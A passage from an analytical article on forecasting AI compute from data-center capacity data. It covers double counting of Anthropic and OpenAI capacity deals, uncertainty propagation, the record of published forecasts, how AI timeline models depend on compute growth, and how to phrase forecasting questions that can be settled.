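The target for Project Rainier, the Amazon cluster in Indiana that supplies Anthropic, was easier to check. The Next Web (2026) gives the target as one million Trainium2 chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the campus was about 300,000 short at the end of 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic reported using more than one million Trainium2 chips, though it didn't limit that figure to Indiana. The delay was probably a few months, which is short for construction but enough to move those chips from 2025 into 2026.

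Anthropic's target of nearly 1 GW from Amazon by the end of 2026 is harder to judge. Epoch AI's estimate for the Indiana campus rose from just over 600 MW in late 2025 to 1,037 MW a year later. If the target refers to total Trainium capacity, the Indiana campus alone is enough to meet it. If it means 1 GW of new capacity in 2026, the campus has supplied less than half, and Amazon's other sites would have to provide the rest.

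### How one campus is counted several times

In October 2026, the developer Hut 8 launched a data-center campus in St. Francisville, Louisiana. Parekh reports that it will draw 330 MW to deliver 245 MW of usable compute, starting in the second quarter of 2027. At least four companies can include it in their totals:

- **The developer.** Hut 8 can report 330 MW, or 1 GW if it includes the expansion it hopes to build.
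- **The operator.** Fluidstack, a cloud company, leases and runs the same 330 MW.
- **The lab.** Anthropic will use the 245 MW of compute, which is probably part of its 15 GW of commitments.
- **The chip supplier.** The site will use Google's TPUs, so Broadcom can count the same 245 MW as demand for its chips. 22V Research (2026) reports that Broadcom expects 5 GW of demand from Anthropic in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028.

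Adding those four figures gives 1,150 MW, nearly five times the site's actual IT power. With the planned expansion, the total would be more than 1.8 GW.

The same problem affects OpenAI's largest agreements. *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* describes a plan for 4.5 GW of data centers under Stargate, and OpenAI separately announced a partnership to deploy 10 GW of Nvidia systems. Together with the 10 GW of US contracts, these add up to 24.5 GW, but they could represent little more than 10 GW, because Oracle's data centers are probably part of the US contracts and many of the Nvidia chips would go into the same buildings.

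A list with one row per site avoids this, as long as each site counts toward the lab that uses it. For example, SpaceX owns the chips at Colossus 1 but Anthropic uses them, so the site counts toward Anthropic's total.

### Testing whether a target is feasible

A target becomes easier to judge after conversion into the capacity a lab would have to add each year:

yearly addition needed = (target capacity − current capacity) / years remaining

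The result should then be compared with the new capacity that the industry switches on worldwide, because OpenAI and Anthropic both use data centers outside the US.

Some outside forecasters expect each lab to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The table uses 5.5 GW for OpenAI and 5 GW for Anthropic. Parekh takes the Anthropic figure from the newsletter Measured AI. For the end of 2027, OpenAI expects capacity in the "low double digits", and Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example. Measured AI projects 9.5 GW for Anthropic by then. The worldwide figures are the earlier estimates from chip deliveries, before taking the US share.

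| IT power added | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 1.3 GW | 3.6 GW | 6.5 GW |
| **Anthropic** | 1.1 GW | 3.6 GW | 4.5 GW |
| **Both labs** | 2.4 GW | 7.2 GW | 11 GW |
| **All AI data centers worldwide** | 10 GW | 19–22 GW | 19–22 GW if the pace doesn't change |
| **The two labs' share** | 24% | 33–38% | 50–58% |

These plans are demanding but possible. If the industry adds no more AI capacity in 2027 than in 2026, the two labs would need at least half of the new capacity. If it adds 30 GW, they would need a little over a third, about the same share as in 2026.

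The result depends on the forecast for Anthropic. OpenAI predicted in its memo that Anthropic would have only 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027, which would reduce the two labs' combined addition to about 9 GW. An analyst at SemiAnalysis forecast more than 10 GW, according to Keel Infrastructure (2026). Anthropic has signed many contracts since OpenAI's memo, so the higher forecasts are probably more realistic.

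Anthropic's spending gives a rough check on the 5 GW it is expected to have at the end of 2026. Parekh cites an estimate of about $200 million a month to lease the chips for the Louisiana site, or $9.8 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At the Louisiana price, that would pay for about 4 GW. Half of the money went to short-term capacity that costs significantly more, though some of Anthropic's older chips may cost less. Anthropic would need to add a lot of capacity in the fourth quarter to reach 5 GW by December.

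The cloud companies' recent additions provide another check on the supply. Microsoft and Amazon have together been adding nearly 8 GW a year, and the SemiAnalysis analyst estimates that about half of the capacity they bring online serves OpenAI and Anthropic. That would be roughly 4 GW of the 7.2 GW the labs need in 2026. The other 3.2 GW would have to come from Oracle, Google, SpaceX, CoreWeave and smaller suppliers. If Microsoft and Amazon kept the same pace in 2027, those other suppliers would have to provide about 7 GW, more than twice as much as in 2026.

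Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Most of the compute it will use in 2027 should therefore already be under contract, and new deals signed in late 2026 should mainly add capacity in 2028.

OpenAI's goal of 30 GW by 2030 doesn't require it to add capacity faster after 2027. Growing from 12 GW at the end of 2027 to 30 GW at the end of 2030 would take 6 GW a year, slightly less than the 6.5 GW needed in 2027. Over the five years from the end of 2025, the goal implies average power growth of 74% a year. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, so extending that trend to 2030 would give a forecast far above the company's goal.

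OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also hoped for 250 GW by 2033, which The Information considers unlikely. Reaching that from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 would require adding an average of 31 GW a year for eight years, about one and a half times what all AI data centers worldwide are adding in 2026. But developers added 36 GW to the US pipeline in the first quarter of 2026 alone, so comparing even this target with pipeline additions would make it look easy.

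## Forecasting AI compute from capacity data

Each capacity figure describes a different stage of a data center's development, so it is useful for forecasting some years but not much use for others. A forecaster has to choose the figure that fits the forecast date, decide which input is limiting growth, and include the uncertainty in the result.

### Which figures lead and which lag

| Figure | What it informs | Reason |
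|---|---|---|
| **Pipeline additions** | Capacity roughly three to eight years ahead | Development takes 5.3 years for the largest hyperscalers and 8.4 for others |
| **Large-load commitments** | Capacity about three years ahead or later | Utilities need years to install equipment |
| **Construction starts** | Capacity one to two years ahead | The median large project takes 18 months to build |
| **Chip sales** | Compute one or two quarters ahead | Operators have to install the chips |
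| **Energized capacity** | Compute now | Chips can already run there |
| **Electricity use** | Compute in the recent past | Sites increase their load gradually |

A developer may work on a project privately for years before disclosing it, so some projects open sooner after entering the pipeline than the full development time suggests.

Electricity use is the weakest guide to AI compute. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) that data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. Electricity use grew more slowly partly because most data centers in the IEA's total still do other work, and partly because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

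### Deciding what is scarce

Chips can't run without a powered building, and an empty building does no computing, so the scarcer of the two sets the total:

running AI compute = the smaller of (energized IT power for AI × H100e per GW) and (H100e delivered)

Suppose operators have 10 GW of IT power for AI, enough to run 12 million H100e, but have only 9 million H100e of chips. A quarter of the power is unused, and another 5 GW would add no compute until more chips arrive. If the operators had 15 million H100e of chips instead, additional power would add compute immediately.

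Several sources suggest that power is the limit in 2026. Hispa writes that grid connections and local approval, not capital, now decide which projects go ahead, though his company sells data for choosing sites. Wade (2026), in *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion*, reports that about 600 GW of proposed US projects were still seeking electricity, but many of those are speculative. Developers' purchases are more convincing evidence. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that orders for gas turbines to power data centers rose 70% in 2025. BloombergNEF attributes the shift to on-site gas to grid delays and the large rewards for starting early.

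Chips are scarce too. Eco-Business lists shortages of electrical transformers, grid connections and high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. The increase shows that compute was scarce, but it could have come from a shortage of either buildings or chips.

The time delivered chips sit unused is a better test of whether powered buildings are in short supply. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to put delivered hardware into use, and by late 2025 it took only weeks. If CoreWeave had been short of powered buildings, its chips would probably have sat unused for longer. But CoreWeave is one company, and it may have timed its orders to match its buildings.

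Money doesn't yet seem to be the main limit on AI compute growth. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US GDP, and to take up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the buildout. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing such sums will expand in steps, checking the returns before committing more. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* finds that current growth could continue until 2030 but names investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons it might not. Forecasters can mostly ignore this risk for 2027 but not for 2030.

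### Combining the uncertainties

An estimate of AI compute is a product of several uncertain factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(compute) = ln(capacity) + ln(share completed) + ln(IT share) + ln(AI share) + ln(H100e per GW)

The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. If the errors are independent, then

variance of ln(compute) = sum of the variances of the logarithms of the factors

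If each factor is roughly lognormal, its 90% range spans 3.29 standard deviations on the log scale, so its standard deviation on that scale is ln(high / low) / 3.29.

For example, JLL counted 66 GW under construction in North America in mid-2026. The ranges below are used to estimate how much AI compute those projects will add by the end of 2027. They are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections. The IT share goes up to 100% because JLL may already be measuring IT power. Chip efficiency is in millions of H100e per gigawatt of IT power.

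| Factor | 90% range | Midpoint | Variance of the logarithm | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Completed by the end of 2027** | 25–60% | 39% | 0.071 | 58% |
| **Chip efficiency** | 1.0–1.6 | 1.26 | 0.020 | 17% |
| **AI share** | 60–95% | 75% | 0.020 | 16% |
| **IT share** | 71–100% | 85% | 0.010 | 9% |
| **All four** | – | – | 0.121 | 100% |

The midpoints, which are geometric means, give about 26 GW of completed capacity and 21 million H100e. The total standard deviation is the square root of 0.121, or 0.35, so the 90% range extends by a factor of about 1.8 in each direction, from 12 to 37 million H100e. Multiplying all the low values together and all the high values together would give 7 to 60 million, which is too wide because four independent factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

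Most of the uncertainty in the forecast comes from the share of capacity completed by the deadline. Narrowing the estimate of that share to 30–50% would shrink the final range to 13–32 million H100e, while learning the exact IT share would only shrink it to 12–36 million. Checking the schedules of large sites is therefore a better use of limited time than refining the peak PUE.

The factors aren't fully independent. Strong demand for AI could make builders finish faster and also raise the AI share. A correlation of 0.5 between these two widens the range to 11–40 million. Other links narrow the range, since a building that opens late usually gets newer chips.

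The result can also help show whether chips or buildings are the scarcer input. If the world's AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year and 72% of it still went to the United States, US sites would have to install about 56 million H100e between mid-2026 and the end of 2027. That is well above the building-based range, even though JLL's figure includes Canada. Some of the chips could go into older buildings, sites JLL has missed, or fast projects that started after June. Unless these add a lot of capacity, either chip sales will slow or chips will sit unused until buildings are ready. For 2027, a forecaster should give more weight to the building-based estimate than to the trend in chip sales.

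### What one new quarter should change

The reported 19% fall in pipeline additions in early 2026, from about 44 GW to 36 GW, should barely change a forecast for the following year. Even if 2% of the lost 8 GW or so would have opened within 12 months, which is a generous assumption, the forecast for new capacity would fall by 0.17 GW. That is 1% of the roughly 17 GW a year that the example above assumes will be completed.

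Part of the reported fall may also be noise. A simple way to allow for this is to shrink the reported change:

believable change = reported change × variance of real changes / (variance of real changes + variance of revisions)

Changes are measured in logarithms for this calculation. Wood Mackenzie's first revisions, of 9% and 78%, have a standard deviation of about 0.35. If real quarterly changes have a standard deviation of 0.25, the reported change gets a weight of 0.34, and the 19% fall in additions shrinks to about 7%. The effect on the one-year forecast is about a third of 1%. The weight is a rough estimate, and additions may not have fallen at all, because both revisions were upward.

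A lasting fall in additions to the pipeline would reduce construction mostly in the 2030s. If developers added 8 GW less every quarter for three years, the pipeline would be about 100 GW smaller. At a completion rate of about one-third, they would build around 34 GW less.

News about completions should change a one-year forecast much more. The example implies that developers will complete about 8.5 GW every six months. Suppose JLL's next report shows 5.5 GW. If the missing 3 GW opens a few months late, the estimate for the end of 2027 doesn't change. If the slower pace continues for all three half-years, the estimate falls by about 35%, from 21 million to 13 million H100e. To judge whether the shortfall is a short delay or a lasting slowdown, the forecaster should check whether the delayed sites have roofs, cooling equipment and power connections.

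Changes in chip sales affect total compute even sooner. If the world had about 39 million H100e in autumn 2026 and that total had been growing 2.6-fold a year, manufacturers delivered about 8 million in the latest quarter. If those deliveries fell 19%, the world total one quarter later would be about 4% lower than it would otherwise have been.

### Published forecasts and their record

| Publisher | Forecast | What it covers | Method |
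|---|---|---|---|
| **Wood Mackenzie, via Wade** | 110 GW by 2030 | US data centers | Planned projects, less expected attrition |
| **S&P Global** | 183.2 GW by 2030 | Grid power for US data centers, including crypto mines | Market model |
| **IEA, via Euronews** | About 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 | Electricity use worldwide | Scenario based on governments' stated policies |
| **Epoch AI** | 20–30 GW by late 2027 | US AI data centers | Projection of AI power demand |
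| **Epoch AI** | 3.3 GW, with no date | Largest planned AI site | Estimate for one campus |

Wood Mackenzie forecasts 40% less capacity than S&P Global but faster growth. Wade reports that Wood Mackenzie expects grid-connected capacity to nearly quadruple in four years, which implies growth of about 40% a year from a starting level of just under 30 GW. S&P Global starts from 64.4 GW in 2025 and expects growth of 23% a year, so much of the disagreement is about how much capacity exists now.

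The state forecasts help explain why S&P Global's numbers are high. S&P Global expects Virginia's demand to rise 27.7% in 2026 to 16.6 GW, which puts the 2025 level at 13 GW. Dominion's data-center load at the grid's peak in 2025 was 4 GW. Other utilities also serve the state's data centers, but the gap suggests S&P Global is counting something closer to capacity than to metered load. Its forecasts for Texas (13.5 GW, up 35.9%), Ohio (5.3 GW), Georgia (4.1 GW), Iowa (3.5 GW) and Indiana (1.6 GW) probably have the same problem. Together, the six states would add about 12 GW in 2026.

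Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives the IEA's figure as 1,000 TWh a year, which is an average load of 114 GW. If data centers use 60–80% of their capacity on average, that load requires 143 to 190 GW of capacity. S&P Global therefore forecasts about as much capacity for the United States alone as the IEA's scenario implies for the whole world. The two figures are consistent only if much of S&P Global's total is power that sites have reserved but rarely draw.

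The IEA also expects slower AI growth than chip sales suggest. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it projects that the electricity use of AI-focused data centers will triple by about 2030, or grow about 25% a year. For AI compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year on that much electricity, compute per watt would have to double every year. Compute per watt across OpenAI's fleet rose by only about 40% in 2025, while OpenAI was adding Blackwell chips quickly. The IEA says that bottlenecks make the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that growth after 2030 could be higher.

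Epoch AI published its forecast of 20–30 GW with the database it launched in November 2025. At the time, it thought US AI data centers were using about 5 GW. Later data on chip sales imply about 12.5 GW of IT power at the end of 2025 and another 14 to 16 GW during 2026. If these figures are right, the US will reach the forecast range about a year early, largely because Epoch's 5 GW starting estimate was too low.

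The 3.3 GW site is Microsoft's Fairwater, which Epoch AI expected to hold about 5 million H100e. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training run would need half that two years later. The largest site's size helps in judging whether a developer can train a model in one place, but it's a poor guide to national capacity because it's only about a tenth of the 30 GW. Plans for single sites also change more than the national total does. Crusoe, for example, cut its planned Goodnight campus in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three.

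In June 2025, S&P Global forecast that US data centers would need 58 GW of grid power by the end of the year. It later reported 64.4 GW, so the forecast was 10% too low. The error in growth was much larger. Demand grew 25% in 2025, so it must have started the year at about 51.5 GW. The forecast therefore implied an increase of 6.5 GW, about half the 12.9 GW later reported, although half the year had already passed when S&P Global made it. Some of the error may come from revisions to the 2024 level. Between June 2025 and April 2026, S&P Global also raised its 2030 forecast by 56%, from 117.1 GW to 183.2 GW. That revision is nearly as large as the current gap between its forecast and Wood Mackenzie's.

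A second test is AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025 as part of a scenario about rapid AI progress. It projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year through December 2027, or 3.4-fold in 18 months. Epoch AI's estimates imply faster growth, roughly 4.5-fold between spring 2025 and autumn 2026. The forecast also projected that the leading AI company's compute would grow from about 500,000 H100e to 15–20 million by the end of 2027. If OpenAI reaches 12 GW by then and fills it with GB200s, it would have about 14.5 million, so this projection could turn out nearly right.

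All three national and global forecasts were too low, but they cover the same boom, so they don't show that such forecasts are always too low. Developers' own opening dates, by contrast, have tended to be too early, which overstates how soon capacity will be available.

### How forecasts of AI progress use compute

Many forecasts of AI progress depend on effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. A simple example is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from a research group that measures what AI systems can do. It estimates when AI will be able to do 99% of the work of AI research and development:

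S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

*S* is software efficiency and *S′* is how fast it improves. *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. As *f* rises, people concentrate on the tasks that remain, which speeds up research. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, *v* is how quickly automation increases with effective compute, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labor and compute, while β sets how much harder further improvements become.

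METR assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. It draws the other parameters from ranges and gets a median date of 2032.

An error in the level of compute matters little in this model. METR chooses the parameters so that, in January 2026, software efficiency is improving fivefold a year and AI can do 25–50% of research tasks. If every compute figure were 30% too low, METR would choose different parameters to match those starting conditions, and the predicted date would stay the same.

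Errors in estimating compute growth change the forecast date of 99% automation. With every parameter near the middle of METR's range, the equations reach 99% automation in early 2033. If compute grows only 2-fold a year until 2029, the date moves to early 2034. METR found that β and *v* had the largest effects on the date among the parameters it tested.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found a much stronger effect. They forecast AI's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete with a given reliability. In their model,

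future horizon growth = future compute growth × past horizon growth / past compute growth

If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves, so the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every 7. One estimate, based on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, is that AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the estimated delay was seven years.

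The effect is so large because their model assumes that better algorithms come only from experiments that use compute. Under that assumption, a slowdown in compute also slows software progress, and extra AI labor can't make up for it. They tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a fairly steady relationship between compute and time horizon. They don't consider this decisive, partly because the relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models.

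More recent evidence suggests that AI labor is already speeding up research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report, not new data on power or buildings.

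If the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, comes in 2027, projects added to the pipeline over the next few quarters will open too late to affect its date. How labs divide the compute they already have matters more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In the paper's example of a company's current allocation, that research uses 64% of compute, so the limit would cut it by about three-quarters, a far bigger change than a typical error in a capacity series.

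Capacity data matter more for forecasts that extend into the 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that limits on chip production, investment or energy could slow the growth of compute and, as a result, of AI capabilities.

### Writing a question that can be settled

"Will US data-center growth slow in 2027?" can't be settled because it doesn't define growth. A usable question names the series, the vintage, the stage counted, the period and the date of the answer. For example:

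> How many gigawatts of disclosed capacity did developers add to the US pipeline in the first quarter of 2027? The answer is the first figure for that quarter published in a public summary of Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* report, regardless of later revisions. The question is void if no summary includes the figure by September 30, 2027.

The vintage matters most, since the revised and first-published figures disagree about whether additions fell in the first quarter of 2026.

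Wood Mackenzie reports additions for the first quarter of 2026 in its "Q2 2026" edition, so readers could take "the Q1 report" in a forecasting question to mean the wrong quarter. The example uses a public summary because the full report costs $5,990.

Public summaries sometimes disagree, so forecasters should also specify in each question which one takes priority. Connelly writes that capacity in advanced discussions with utilities grew from 37 GW "in Q1 2026" to 107 GW, while Solar Builder dates the 37 GW to the fourth quarter of 2025. Connelly puts the share of the pipeline under active development at 43%, while Solar Builder puts it at about 40%, so the answer to a question with a 42% threshold would depend on the source.

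A question about running capacity is more relevant to AI compute in the near future:

> As of June 30, 2028, what is the total IT power of the US buildings with 2027 opening dates in Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers database? The total includes all such buildings, even those at sites added after the question opened.

The six-month wait gives Epoch AI time to confirm openings and find missing sites. Including new sites brings the answer closer to total US growth but also makes it depend on how hard Epoch AI searches. Limiting the count to sites already in a saved copy of the database would remove that problem but leave out projects that nobody had found yet. The forecaster should choose between the two versions before making a forecast.
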